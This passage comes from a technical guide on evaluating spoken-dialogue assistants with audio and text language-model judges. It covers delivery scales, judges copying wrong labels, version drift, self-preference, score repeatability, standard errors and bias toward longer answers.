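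Joining helped much less with speaking rate. The best of the 16 set-ups reached 63.7% accuracy, still 14 points below people, and that figure is probably a little high because it was selected as the best of 16. Giving the judge the correct transcript lowered accuracy on this task to 39.1%.

A newer test by Jeon and colleagues had more encouraging results for speaking rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the recording with the requested pace in 88.9% of pairs, close to the 91.0% for humans, and GPT-4o Audio did so in 77.6%. These pairs were probably easier because the speakers had deliberately read the same text at different speeds. Manakul and colleagues used ordinary readings, in which the difference can be slight. Jeon and colleagues also tried joining the clips, but this didn't substantially change accuracy. Joining is therefore worth trying on a sample, but it may not help.

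Another of their results matters more for comparing voice assistants, because two assistants almost never answer a question in the same words. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged speaking style, such as whispering or sounding sad, correctly in 83.8% of cases when two recordings contained the same words, but in only 36.6% when the words differed. Guessing among the three possible answers (either recording or a tie) would give 33.3%. People scored about 86% in both conditions.

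Emphasis showed the opposite pattern. Gemini's accuracy was 43.5% when the words were identical and 56.4% when they differed, while people scored 84% or more. When the sentences are identical, the recordings can be told apart only by small changes in the pitch, loudness and length of one word.

Simple programs can measure speaking rate, volume and the length of pauses, so developers don't need a judge for these. An audio judge is more useful for questions that require interpretation, such as whether a pause sounds thoughtful or broken.

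### Hearing the user's tone and acting on it

The suitable delivery depends partly on how the user spoke. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, tested whether judges take this into account. They created two recordings of each of 189 user sentences, spoken with different emotions, and one suitable reply for each recording. For "I got the job", a suitable reply might be congratulations, or a gentle question if the voice sounds miserable.

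In the normal condition, the judge heard one version of the user's sentence and chose between the replies. In the matching condition, it heard both versions and had to match each with its reply. In some prompts, the researchers also told the judge to pay attention to emotion and tone.

| Judge | One version | One version, with the reminder | Matching both | Matching both, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
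| Gemini-3-Pro | 55.2% | 65.3% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 52.4% | 58.7% | 79.4% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 53.8% | 57.1% | 55.9% |

Guessing gives 50%. Gemini-3-Pro could tell the two tones apart when it heard them side by side, but it made little use of tone when it heard only one recording, as in an ordinary evaluation. A test that always presents contrasting recordings together would greatly overstate how well this judge performs in ordinary use.

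Miller and colleagues then tested each judge separately on naming the user's emotion and on choosing a reply when the emotion was given in text. Even on items where Gemini-3-Pro passed both tests, it chose the wrong reply 26% of the time when it had to do both steps together. Having the judge write down the user's emotion before grading the reply might prevent some of these errors, but the study didn't test remedies, and the judge could write down the wrong emotion and then grade by it.

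The five human annotators' accuracy ranged from 62% to 100%, so some items were hard for people too. The evidence is clearer for longer conversations in which the user becomes frustrated at one of two points and the right reply depends on which point it was. People chose correctly in 88% to 92% of cases, while Gemini-3-Pro scored 51.6% even when prompted to track the change in mood.

### Copying the answer from the prompt

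Developers sometimes add information to the prompt to help the judge, such as a written summary of the sound, as in TRACE, or a reference label giving the supposedly correct answer. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, tested what happens when this information is wrong. A judge that relies on the recording should reject the wrong information.

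The researchers used 240 recordings of actors speaking one of two neutral sentences in eight emotions. The judge had to name the emotion, which the words did not reveal. In the summary test, it received the recording and a text description of the sound, including a wrong emotion label said to come from a classifier. In the reference test, it received the recording and a wrong reference label, which the researchers placed before the question, after it, in the system instructions or in a hint within the rubric.

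| Judge | Correct from the recording alone | Correct with a wrong label in the summary | Follows the wrong label in the summary | Follows a wrong reference, by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 47% | 10% | 86% | 58–85% |
| GPT-Audio-1.5 | 29% | 0% | 100% | 45–99% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 35% | 0% | 100% | 64–97% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 13% | 5% | 91% | 18–57% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 68% | 38% | 52% | 16–41% |
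| Voxtral-Small | 17% | 0% | 86% | 4–25% |

Five of the six judges almost always followed the summary when it contradicted their own assessment of the recording. Audio-Flamingo-3, which recognised emotions best without help, followed the wrong label less often, but still about half the time.

The position of a reference label had a large effect. GPT-Audio-1.5 followed 45% of wrong labels placed after the question and 99% of those in the rubric hint. Voxtral-Small rarely followed the reference, but that doesn't show that it used the audio, because even with a correct reference it named the right emotion only 32% of the time.

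Copying is easy to miss when the labels are right. Park and colleagues also gave the judges summaries with the classifier's real predictions and no recording, and five of the six scored 80%, exactly the classifier's own accuracy. A developer who switched Gemini-3-Flash from recordings to these summaries would see its accuracy rise from 47% to 80% and might conclude that the summary helps it reason about sound, but the classifier alone would be just as accurate and cost less.

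Park and colleagues repeated the tests with language in place of emotion, asking whether a recording was in English, French, German or Japanese. Four judges scored 97% or more despite a wrong label in the summary. The researchers conclude that judges copy a label only when they can't recognise the property from the sound. But the summaries contained transcripts, and Gemini-3-Flash identified every language from the transcript alone, so it could have rejected the wrong label without using the sound. Voxtral-Small must have relied largely on the text, since it scored 3% from the recordings alone, 99% from the transcripts, and 72% when it received both along with the wrong label.

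The reference test is better evidence because it involves no transcript. Gemini-3-Flash never followed a wrong language label in that test, which supports the researchers' explanation. Audio-Flamingo-3 is an exception to that explanation. It identified 99% of the languages from sound alone but followed 89% of the wrong labels in the rubric hint, so a judge that can hear the right answer can still follow a wrong one in the prompt.

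*SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) supplies measurements in a less binding form, as probabilities that the judge is told it can overrule. The judge, Gemini-3.1-Pro, was given audio of an English sentence and two Japanese versions of it, and decided which version was better on five properties, including emotion and timing. People called a tie in 55.1% of these verdicts, while Gemini did so in only 19.8%. The researchers tested candidate measurements against human verdicts on 315 comparisons and kept only those that predicted those verdicts. They then converted each measurement into probabilities, such as a 60% chance that people would call a tie.

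On 290 new comparisons, the hints raised agreement with people on the five properties from 42.3 to 48.5, on a measure that gives equal weight to a win for either response and a tie. A typical human listener scores 78.8. Accuracy on the overall winner fell from 71.3% to 69.9%, which could be chance. The gain is modest, and it doesn't show whether Gemini weighed the hints against the sound or simply adopted them. A test with deliberately wrong hints would distinguish the two.

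### A scale for delivery

The following scale adds delivery to the content and style scales proposed earlier and is equally untested.

| Score | Delivery: how the answer sounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Works against the message throughout, like a cheerful voice giving bad news |
| 2 | Clashes with the message or the user's mood in one part, or is too fast or slow to follow |
| 3 | Doesn't clash, but sounds flat where a person would have shown some feeling |
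| 4 | Suits the message and the user, apart from one misplaced pause, stress or change of tone |
| 5 | Suits the message and the user throughout |

The judge needs the user's recording as well as the answer, so that it can determine which tone would be appropriate. Noise, glitches and mispronounced words belong in a separate score for technical quality. If the user asked for a particular delivery, such as a whisper, yes/no criteria for each part of the request work better than this scale.

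A lively voice gets no extra points here, and a plain voice reading out a train time can score 5 because the situation calls for no feeling. The prompt should include this rule, because judges seem to like cheerfulness more than people do. When Huo and colleagues had speech judges compare happy and neutral readings of the same sentence, the judges preferred the happy one at an average rate of 0.531, compared with 0.407 for human listeners. Both groups marked down sad readings, though people did so more heavily. The recordings had no conversational context, so a sad voice might score better in a conversation where it fits.

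### Checking that the score depends on the sound

The most direct check is to keep the words the same and change how they are spoken. A team can write 40 short answers and record each one twice, once with a suitable delivery and once with an unsuitable one. For example, comforting words could be recorded in a warm voice and in a bored voice. A speech synthesiser that accepts style instructions can produce the recordings, but someone should listen to all of them first, because the synthesiser may ignore the instructions.

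The judge then grades each recording in a separate request, with the same prompt text. If there are no ties, a judge that guesses will give the suitable version the higher delivery score in about 20 of the 40 pairs, and will do so in 27 or more only about once in fifty attempts. A result near 20 means the judge isn't using the sound, at least for differences of this kind. The content scores should stay the same within each pair. If they change with the voice, the content prompt needs a clearer instruction to ignore the voice, or a transcript in place of the recording.

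The whole check takes 80 judge calls. Twenty or so recordings are enough for each of these smaller ones:

| Change | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Remove the recording and keep the rest of the prompt | The judge declines to grade delivery |
| Replace a correct label or measurement in the prompt with a wrong one | The score stays the same |
| Make the recording six decibels louder | The score stays the same |
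| Submit one recording as both answers in a comparison | The judge calls a tie |
| Add recordings of people speaking well and badly | The scores match what listeners would give |

The last of these is meant to catch errors in level like the one StyleSet revealed. If a judge gives an assistant the same realism score as recorded actors, but listeners can easily tell the two apart, the team shouldn't use that score as a release threshold.

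The judge's written explanations are a poor substitute for these checks. Huo and colleagues searched the explanations for words that named what they had changed. There was no mention of loudness in the explanations from UniSRM, a model trained to judge speech, although making a clip louder raised the scores it gave. Explanations from all the judges relied on general terms such as "naturalness" and "prosody". The change named most often was a repeated passage, which was identified at most 28% of the time. An explanation that names a word or a moment is more useful because a listener can check it against the recording.

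Huo and colleagues recommend giving all recordings the same loudness and trimming silence from both ends before judging. In one of their tests, a second of silence at each end made UniSRM reject a clip almost every time in comparisons, but hardly changed the clip's grade when it was judged alone. A developer should measure the delay before an answer starts separately, since users notice it, and should leave pauses within the answer unchanged.

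If a judge fails the check with matched recordings, the team can still use that judge or a text judge to score content, and use programs to measure pace, pauses and volume. The team will need people to listen to a sample to assess tone.

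## Choosing the judge model and checking that its scores repeat

Scores depend on which model is the judge, whether it reads transcripts or listens to recordings. Two judges using the same rubric can give the same answers very different scores, and one judge can give the same answer a 4 on one run and a 3 on the next. Developers need to know how large both effects are before concluding that a difference in scores reflects a difference between systems.

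### Four scores for the same system

In MTalk-Bench, Du and colleagues had people and three audio judges check spoken answers against the same yes/no criteria. The table shows the percentage of criteria met for four of the 11 entries and the average across all 11.

| Entry | Human raters | GPT-4o Realtime as judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Qwen-Omni-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 77.38 | 77.33 | 69.50 | 84.01 |
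| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 71.82 | 67.34 | 52.91 | 82.72 |
| Kimi-Audio | 55.17 | 70.66 | 58.17 | 77.98 |
| AnyGPT | 32.76 | 55.05 | 11.44 | 40.06 |
| Average of all 11 | 61.7 | 66.7 | 50.9 | 74.5 |

The human raters and all three judges ranked GPT-4o Realtime above Kimi-Audio. But if one company reported Kimi-Audio's score from Qwen-Omni-Turbo (77.98) and another reported GPT-4o Realtime's score from Gemini (69.50), Kimi-Audio would appear to be better by more than eight points.

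Adding a fixed number of points to a strict judge's scores wouldn't solve this, because the gap varies by model. Gemini's scores are 8 points below the human scores for GPT-4o Realtime and 21 below for AnyGPT, but 3 above for Kimi-Audio. The close match between 77.38 and 77.33 is also weak evidence of agreement with people, because the judge that produced it scored AnyGPT 22 points higher than people did.

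Each judge graded all 2,970 answers, while the human raters supplied 1,599 usable assessments, so the human column doesn't cover exactly the same answers. Sampling may therefore explain part of the gap between people and judges, but it can't explain the gaps between the judges, since they all graded the same answers.

### A new version is a new judge

The most detailed measurements of these differences come from written essays. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays from 0 to 1,000. The models' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 below it, a spread of 219 points. Their correlations with the human scores did not reveal this spread, since all were between 0.47 and 0.56. On English essays, the gap between the highest and lowest model averages was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed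 by about 1%.

Replacing a judge with its successor also moved the average score for the same Portuguese essays.

| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A drop of 133 points is 13% of the scale, equivalent to 0.53 points on a scale from 1 to 5. That is about as large as LLaMA-Omni's lead over its nearest rival on written answers in 2024. A team that upgraded its judge between two releases of an assistant could see a drop that large even if the assistant hadn't changed.

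Developers should therefore publish the exact version of the judge with every score, and rescore every system when they change the judge. To rescore, they need to have saved the answers, both text and audio, and the judge's prompt and settings. A model name may not identify a version, because some providers redirect the same name to newer models. Providers also retire models, and Sunkavalli lost access to one judge partway through the study. A team that runs its own copy of an open-weight judge avoids both problems.

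Rescoring a small fixed set of answers can reveal a change to the judge model that the provider hasn't announced. Sunkavalli found that scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

If the team also has human scores for about 100 answers, it can correct a judge that scores too high or too low on average. In Sunkavalli's tests, this correction reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained because the judges also disagreed with people about particular essays. The tests used essays with human scores from online correction services, so a voice team shouldn't assume 20 answers will be enough for its own judge.

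### Does the judge favour its own family?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers from its own model or model family. One way to test for it is to compare the judge's ranking of its own family with the rankings given by human raters and an unrelated judge. A high score alone doesn't prove self-preference, because the family's answers may be good or the judge may score every model highly. If only the related judge ranks the family higher than people do, self-preference is a likely explanation. If the unrelated judge does too, the cause is more likely a preference that many models share, such as one for thorough answers.

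Two of the MTalk-Bench judges were also entries in the benchmark, so the published scores allow a small version of this test. The table shows each entry's rank out of 11.

| Contestant and form of scoring | Human raters | GPT-4o Realtime as judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Qwen-Omni-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime, yes/no criteria | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| GPT-4o Realtime, comparisons | 4th | 1st | 1st | 5th |
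| Qwen-Omni-Turbo, yes/no criteria | 4th | 7th | 7th | 2nd |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo, comparisons | 3rd | 7th | 7th | 4th |

The first row can't show whether a judge is biased towards GPT-4o Realtime, because every judge ranks it first. Its average lead over the next five systems in the human ranking is slightly more informative. That lead is 6.8 points by its own scoring, 6.0 by human scoring and 11.6 by Gemini's, which gives little sign of favouritism.

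In comparisons, GPT-4o Realtime ranked itself first, while people ranked it fourth. Gemini, an unrelated judge, also ranked it first, so the result doesn't look like self-preference.

Qwen-Omni-Turbo's scores on the criteria are more suspicious, since it ranked itself second while people ranked it fourth and the other judges ranked it seventh. But its scores for the systems it ranked second to sixth are only one point apart, so a tiny change would reorder them. In comparisons, it ranked itself fourth, while people ranked it third. The other two judges may have underrated it, but with only one system from each family, there is no way to tell. A stronger test would include several systems per family, with human ratings of the same answers.

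A spoken-dialogue model can also be related to a judge through its training data. LLaMA-Omni's training answers came from a Llama model, so a Llama judge would be scoring imitations of its own family's output. The safest choice is a judge unrelated to any system in the test. If that isn't possible, a team can use two judges from different families and check whether their rankings agree. Averaging their raw scores would bring back the problem of judges scoring at different levels.

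### What MM-JudgeBias measured

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested for self-preference in judges that grade answers to questions about images. This was a side check in a benchmark that mainly measures whether a judge uses everything it receives. Lee and colleagues tested 26 models on the benchmark, which has 1,804 samples. The judge scores a response from 1 to 10, then scores it again after a change to the question or the image. The score should fall when a black rectangle replaces the image, but it should not change when an unrelated image is added to a question that needs none.

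When the score ought to fall, the benchmark measures how much of the possible drop took place. If y is the original score and ŷ the score after the change, the result is the average of

max(0, y − ŷ) / (y − 1)

over all samples where y is above 1. A response that falls from 9 to 7 gets 2/8 = 0.25. With the black image, the average was 0.29 across all judges, 0.91 for Gemini-3-Pro and 0.19 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 often kept giving high scores to answers about a picture it could no longer see. A voice team can use the same formula when it removes the recording from a request for a delivery score.

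Three of the judge models had also written responses, so as a side check Lee and colleagues compared the scores these judges gave their own responses with the scores they gave the others. The judges tended to score their own higher. The protocol uses no human ratings of the responses, so it can't fully separate favouritism from real differences in quality. The result is a reason to test newer judges for favouritism, but it doesn't show how large the problem is for speech.

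### Why the same judge gives different scores

To produce a score, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words and picks one. Suppose it gives "4" a probability of 60% and "3" a probability of 40%. At temperature 1, it draws at random with those probabilities, so two runs agree only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. At temperature 0, it always picks the more probable score, 4, which is more repeatable but hides how close the two scores were. Sampling the score many times at temperature 1 and averaging gives about 3.6, which reflects the probability of both scores.

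Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical results. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 items five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of an item's five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The average scores ranked the items about equally well at all three temperatures, with a Spearman correlation near 0.88 against the known order.

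Averages over a test set repeat much better than single verdicts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examines the judge in Arena-Hard, a benchmark for text models. A rerun with nothing changed moved the total by about one point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of the prompts. In *ListQA* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times at temperature 0.7. Each model's average varied by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the scores of 10% to 14% of the answers changed between runs. Single scores therefore need their own repeatability check if they will be relied on, even when the average is steady.

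Small differences in the average can still be noise. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, reports ten repeated evaluations with GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model that several voice benchmarks also used as a judge. The uncertainty in the averages was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

These studies used text judges. Chiang and colleagues tested an audio judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that temperature barely affected its correlation with human ratings on StyleSet. That doesn't show whether each recording gets the same score when graded again, which a team can measure by grading 50 recordings three times with nothing changed.

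Changing the prompt can have a larger effect than rerunning it. When the Arena-Hard judge had to output only a verdict label, the change affected 28.2 percentage points more prompts than a rerun did, and the total fell by 4.09 points. *Behind Aggregate Scores* therefore recommends comparing any change of set-up with an unchanged rerun. These figures show that a score without an explanation isn't interchangeable with one that follows an explanation, though they don't show which set-up was closer to human opinion. The LLaMA-Omni and VoiceBench prompts ask for the score alone.

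Reasoning before scoring doesn't reliably make a judge more repeatable. Lee and colleagues ran each judge three times, and the variance between runs for Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.2 whether extended reasoning was on or off. Reasoning lowered the variance for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 1.3 to 1.1, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-30B had a higher variance than the ordinary version, 0.9 against 0.6. Reasoning did usually make the judges more likely to notice missing or mismatched images.

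A judge's scores can also depend on the wording and layout of its prompt. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of tool-using assistants, changing the prompt's format moved one result by more than five percentage points, while changing the temperature of another judge moved its results by at most 0.6. The effect of the format varied with the judge and the model under test, and on hard queries it sometimes reversed. Sunkavalli also had the judges use a reworded rubric, which changed their order from strictest to most lenient considerably in English but little in Portuguese. Before relying on a small lead, a team can reword the rubric without changing its meaning and check whether the lead remains.

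Averaging repeated scores doesn't correct a judge that is always too harsh. Sunkavalli found that one or two runs were enough for a fairly stable essay score. More runs made the estimate more precise but didn't correct the error in its level.

### Does a gap of 0.09 mean anything?

Fang and colleagues tested LLaMA-Omni on the same 199 questions in seven settings. In six, the model streamed speech in chunks while still generating the text of its answer, and in the seventh it synthesised the whole answer at once. GPT-4o judged transcripts of the speech.

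| Sound units per chunk | Judge's score | Word error rate, % | Predicted naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.54 | 9.84 | 3.23 |
| 20 | 3.56 | 9.91 | 3.47 |
| 40 | 3.52 | 10.37 | 3.67 |
| 60 | 3.52 | 10.47 | 3.75 |
| 80 | 3.50 | 10.70 | 3.79 |
| 100 | 3.49 | 10.71 | 3.82 |
| Whole answer | 3.47 | 10.82 | 3.93 |

The highest and lowest scores are 0.09 apart. To see whether that could be chance, a developer needs the standard error, which estimates how much an average would vary if the test used a different sample of questions. It is the standard deviation of the individual scores, s, divided by the square root of the number of questions, n. Fang and colleagues don't report s, but 1.0 is a reasonable assumption for a five-point scale:

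s / √n = 1.0 / √199 = 0.07

Each average has a standard error of 0.07, so its 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 0.14 either way. If the two averages came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of their difference would be √2 × 0.07 = 0.10, and a gap of 0.09 could easily be due to chance.

But every setting answered the same questions, and with the same written answers, because the model always chose the most probable next word and only the chunk size changed. A question that LLaMA-Omni answers badly lowers the score in every setting, so its difficulty shouldn't count as uncertainty about the gap between settings. A paired comparison removes the effect of difficulty by subtracting one setting's score from the other's for each question. The standard error of the gap is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √n.

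The next table shows two invented sets of results with the same average gap.

| Questions where A scores one point higher | No difference | Questions where B scores one point higher | Average gap | Standard error | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 159 | 11 | 0.09 | 0.031 | 2.9 |
| 80 | 57 | 62 | 0.09 | 0.060 | 1.5 |

In the first case, few scores differ and most of those favour A, so the gap is hard to attribute to chance. In the second, many scores differ in both directions, so the gap could easily be noise. The published averages fit either case, and only the scores for individual questions would show which is closer to the truth.

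Comparing the highest and lowest of seven settings also makes a large gap more likely by chance, so the gap would have to be about three standard errors, rather than the usual two, to be statistically significant. Even the first case falls just short of that.

There is other evidence for a small effect. As the chunks get longer, the judge's score falls almost steadily and the word error rate rises at every step. Fang and colleagues describe the change in word error rate as an improvement, but their figures show more errors. The two measures aren't independent, because both use the same Whisper transcripts, but more garbled words could plausibly explain the lower scores. Even if the effect is real, it is too small to guide a product decision. Across the same settings, predicted naturalness varies by 0.70, and the delay before speech starts ranges from about a quarter of a second to 1.75 seconds.

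Extra questions usually help more than extra runs in detecting smaller gaps. Suppose the total variance is 1.0, with 0.8 from real differences between answers and 0.2 from the judge's randomness. Judging each of the 199 answers five times lowers the standard error of one system's average from 0.071 to 0.065. Judging 398 answers once lowers it to 0.050, with fewer than half as many judge calls. Repeats are more useful when a single verdict matters. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examines how many repeats are needed by using 50 verdicts per item and testing how stable the majority is in smaller samples.

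### A judge trained for speech

A developer can also use a smaller model trained specifically to judge speech. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SageLM*, built one from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that accepts audio. Their judge takes the user's request as text and two answers as audio, and gives a verdict and an explanation for each of five aspects. Four concern content: truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The fifth is whether the voice has the emotion, gender or character that the request calls for.

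The training set has 316,544 content examples. Ge and colleagues took them from UltraFeedback, a collection of written answers rated by GPT-4, removed mathematics and code, and used seven speech synthesisers to turn the rest into audio. SageLM therefore learned mainly from GPT-4's ratings of answers written to be read. None of SageLM's five aspects covers whether the wording suits a listener, so it can't replace a style score.

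Only 4,270 training examples cover delivery. The researchers synthesised answers in a suitable or unsuitable voice, such as a sad voice for a request that called for happiness, so they knew the right verdict without asking listeners. Training on these examples after the content examples improved the verdicts on delivery without worsening those on content.

SageLM was trained on verdicts together with explanations, and people judged that its explanations matched its verdicts about 91% of the time. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct scores but not sound explanations. In 39 of 100 sampled cases, the resulting explanation contradicted the score.

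The table gives averages for the four content aspects on 728 test examples. Accuracy counts only exact matches between the judge's verdict and the human-checked one. Agreement also gives half a point when only one of the two is a tie.

| Judge | Accuracy, % | Agreement, % |
|---|---|---|
| SageLM | 71.3 | 82.8 |
| Whisper transcripts judged by GPT-4o | 61.3 | 75.4 |
| Whisper transcripts judged by Qwen2.5-32B | 48.6 | 65.5 |
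| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B before training, hearing the audio | 38.7 | 56.6 |

The paper's main result is the 82.8% agreement. Accuracy is more informative, because a judge that called every pair a tie would get at least 50% agreement. The test examples also come from the same source as the training examples, which favours SageLM over judges that had never seen such data.

A second test used real answers from Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. SageLM matched people's choices 81.0% of the time, compared with 53.8% for GPT-4o working from Whisper transcripts. The percentages are consistent with 158 comparisons, enough to make a gap of 27 points convincing. Ge and colleagues attribute much of the gap to Whisper, which made many errors on Kimi-Audio's speech and so led GPT-4o to favour Qwen2.5-Omni. A better recogniser might narrow the gap. SageLM is descended from Qwen2.5-Omni, but given its closer agreement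 with people, self-preference seems to have had little effect here.

On requested emotion, gender and character voices, SageLM's accuracy was between 95.8% and 99.3%, while the untrained model scored about 40%. SageLM's accuracy fell to 82.7% when a request specified both emotion and gender. These numbers are hard to interpret because the paper describes the mix of examples inconsistently. It says that each pair has one correct and one incorrect voice, but also gives proportions in which 80% of pairs have two correct voices. If most pairs were ties, a judge could score well by calling a tie every time. The test also covers only clear differences between synthetic voices, so it gives little evidence of whether SageLM can detect a misplaced pause or a slightly impatient tone.

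A general frontier model can apply any rubric a team writes, including the content, style and delivery scales proposed earlier. Ge and colleagues trained SageLM only to compare two answers on its own five aspects. It gets the user's request as text, so it can't take the user's tone into account, and its agreement with people falls when the two answers together last more than a minute. However, a team can keep the same version of SageLM indefinitely and run it on its own hardware, so customers' recordings don't go to an outside company.

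SageLM was more accurate than GPT-4o reading transcripts, but GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so this result doesn't show that SageLM would beat a frontier model from late 2026. Specialised training also doesn't guarantee robust scores. UniSRM, for example, is sensitive to added silence. In Lee and colleagues' image tests, LLaVA-Critic-72B, a model trained as a judge, had an overall reliability of 0.63, compared with 0.87 for Gemini-3-Pro.

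For most teams, a current general model is the better starting point for judging content and style. A specialised judge is worth trying for many short comparisons of requested emotions or voices, or when recordings can't leave the company. Testing both on fifty pairs from the team's own material that people have already compared would show whether the specialised judge does better.

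## Testing for a preference for longer answers

A judge has a length effect if it favours the longer of two answers regardless of their quality. This matters more in speech than in text because listeners can't skim, and at LLaMA-Omni's speaking rate a 178-word answer takes 65 seconds to hear. The style scale therefore gives higher scores to shorter answers, and a length effect works against this.

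### Do listeners want shorter answers?

Listeners seem to value length less than readers do, though they can still prefer longer answers. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 94 people rated pairs of answers to 100 prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. Some read the answers, and others heard the same words from a speech synthesiser. Longer answers got higher ratings in both groups, but the same increase in length was associated with a rise of 4.92 points among readers and 3.52 among listeners (p = 0.045 for the difference).

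The listeners' preference for longer answers also varied with the voice. In a follow-up with 30 of the prompts, the preference was 1.83 points for a voice speaking about 144 words a minute and 6.68 for one speaking 200. This could be because a fast voice makes a long answer less of a burden, though the voices differed in other ways too. When participants heard the earlier conversation instead of reading it, the effect of length was too small to distinguish from zero.

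These participants were paid to rate answers written for reading, so someone who needs a train time while walking to the station may be less patient. The preferred length also depends on the question. *Hear Me Out* (2023) describes an experiment by Trippas and colleagues in which people preferred longer summaries on screen but shorter ones by voice, provided the question had only one aspect. Rewarding brevity is therefore safer for simple questions than for complicated ones.

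### How the two preferences cancel out

Suppose a team pads an assistant's answers without adding any information. The content scores should stay the same and the style scores should fall. The invented averages below show what happens if the content judge gives longer answers higher scores.

| | Short answers | Padded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Content score deserved | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Content score given | 4.0 | 4.6 |
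| Style score given | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Average of the two scores given | 4.3 | 4.3 |

Padding raised the content score by 0.6 and lowered the style score by 0.6, so the average did not change. With correct content scores, the short answers would have led by 0.3. If content counts for 70% of the total, the padded answers win by 4.42 to 4.18. Depending on the weights, the team could wrongly conclude that padding makes no difference or that it improves the answers. If the judge gave only one overall score, the team could not detect the problem from the scores.

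### Pairs that people had called ties

To test whether judges prefer longer answers, Manakul and colleagues took text conversations from Chatbot Arena and converted the answers to speech. They selected pairs of answers that human voters had called ties and whose transcripts differed by at least five tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so the smallest differences were about four words, or a second and a half of speech. A judge with no length preference should choose the longer and shorter answers equally often. Every judge they tested, including GPT-4o-Audio, chose the longer one more often (p < 0.01).

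The test assumes that a tie means equal quality. But the voters read the answers on a website, and listeners might have preferred the shorter answer in some of these pairs. If so, the judges' preference for length is a bigger problem for speech than the test suggests.

Manakul and colleagues argue that system rankings remain reliable despite this bias. The ranking GPT-4o-Audio produced still had a correlation of 0.90 with the human one. They say this is because ties made up only about 20% of the data and the bias didn't favour any particular system. The second reason holds only if no system's responses are consistently longer than those of its rivals.

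In an invented example, systems X and Y both answer 200 questions. One answer is clearly better on 160 of them, and Y wins those 84 to 76. The other 40 are near-ties, where the judge picks the longer answer 70% of the time.

| | X's wins on clear questions | X's wins on near-ties | X's total | Y's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is longer in half of the near-ties | 76 | 20 | 96 | 104 |
| X is longer in all of the near-ties | 76 | 28 | 104 | 96 |

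The bias is the same in both rows, and near-ties make up 20% of the questions, as in the real data. The bias changes the winner only when the same system always gives the longer answer.

Real voice assistants do differ this much. In *Not the Same Protector* (2026), the median spoken reply was 113 words for GPT, 76 for Claude and 44 for Gemini. The argument is also weaker when comparing two versions of one assistant, because near-ties probably make up more than a fifth of the pairs. A high correlation with human votes gives only limited reassurance, because a judge that favors longer answers, as the voters do, will agree with them more often.

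### What the MTalk-Bench figures can show

Du and colleagues measured how often human raters and three audio judges chose the longer of two spoken answers. The last column shows the percentage of choices for the longer answer minus the percentage for the shorter one.

| Rater | Chose the longer answer, % (95% interval) | Long minus short, points |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 56.5 (53.6–59.3) | 12.9 |
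| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1 (55.2–59.0) | 14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0 (50.1–53.9) | 4.1 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6 (56.7–60.6) | 17.3 |

Du and colleagues say that all the model judges have a strong length bias, substantially greater than that of people. In their table, however, Gemini's figure is less than a third of the human one, and Gemini is the only judge that clearly differs from the human raters. GPT-4o Realtime and Qwen-Omni-Turbo are above the human figure, but the intervals overlap so much that chance could explain both differences.

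These figures also don't separate bias from quality. Suppose the longer answer is better in 56% of pairs because it includes a step that the shorter one leaves out. A judge that always picked the better answer would then have a difference of 12 points without any bias. Gemini's difference of 4.1 points could mean that it is less influenced by padding than people are, or that it gives less credit than people do for useful detail. Du and colleagues also found that very short answers tend to score badly, while extra length brings little benefit once an answer is long enough to be clear. Some of the preference for longer answers therefore probably reflects their quality.

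The human raters and the judges also worked on separate sets of comparisons. The reported difference in duration is 2.1 seconds for Gemini and 4.7 seconds for the human raters, so Gemini may have had a smaller difference to react to. Measuring bias requires showing all judges the same pairs, in which the longer answer is no better than the shorter one.

### Padding an answer without improving it

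A team can create such pairs from its own assistant's answers:

1. Choose about 40 short answers, including some with mistakes.
2. Have a language model rewrite each one at two to three times the length, with no new facts, examples or steps.
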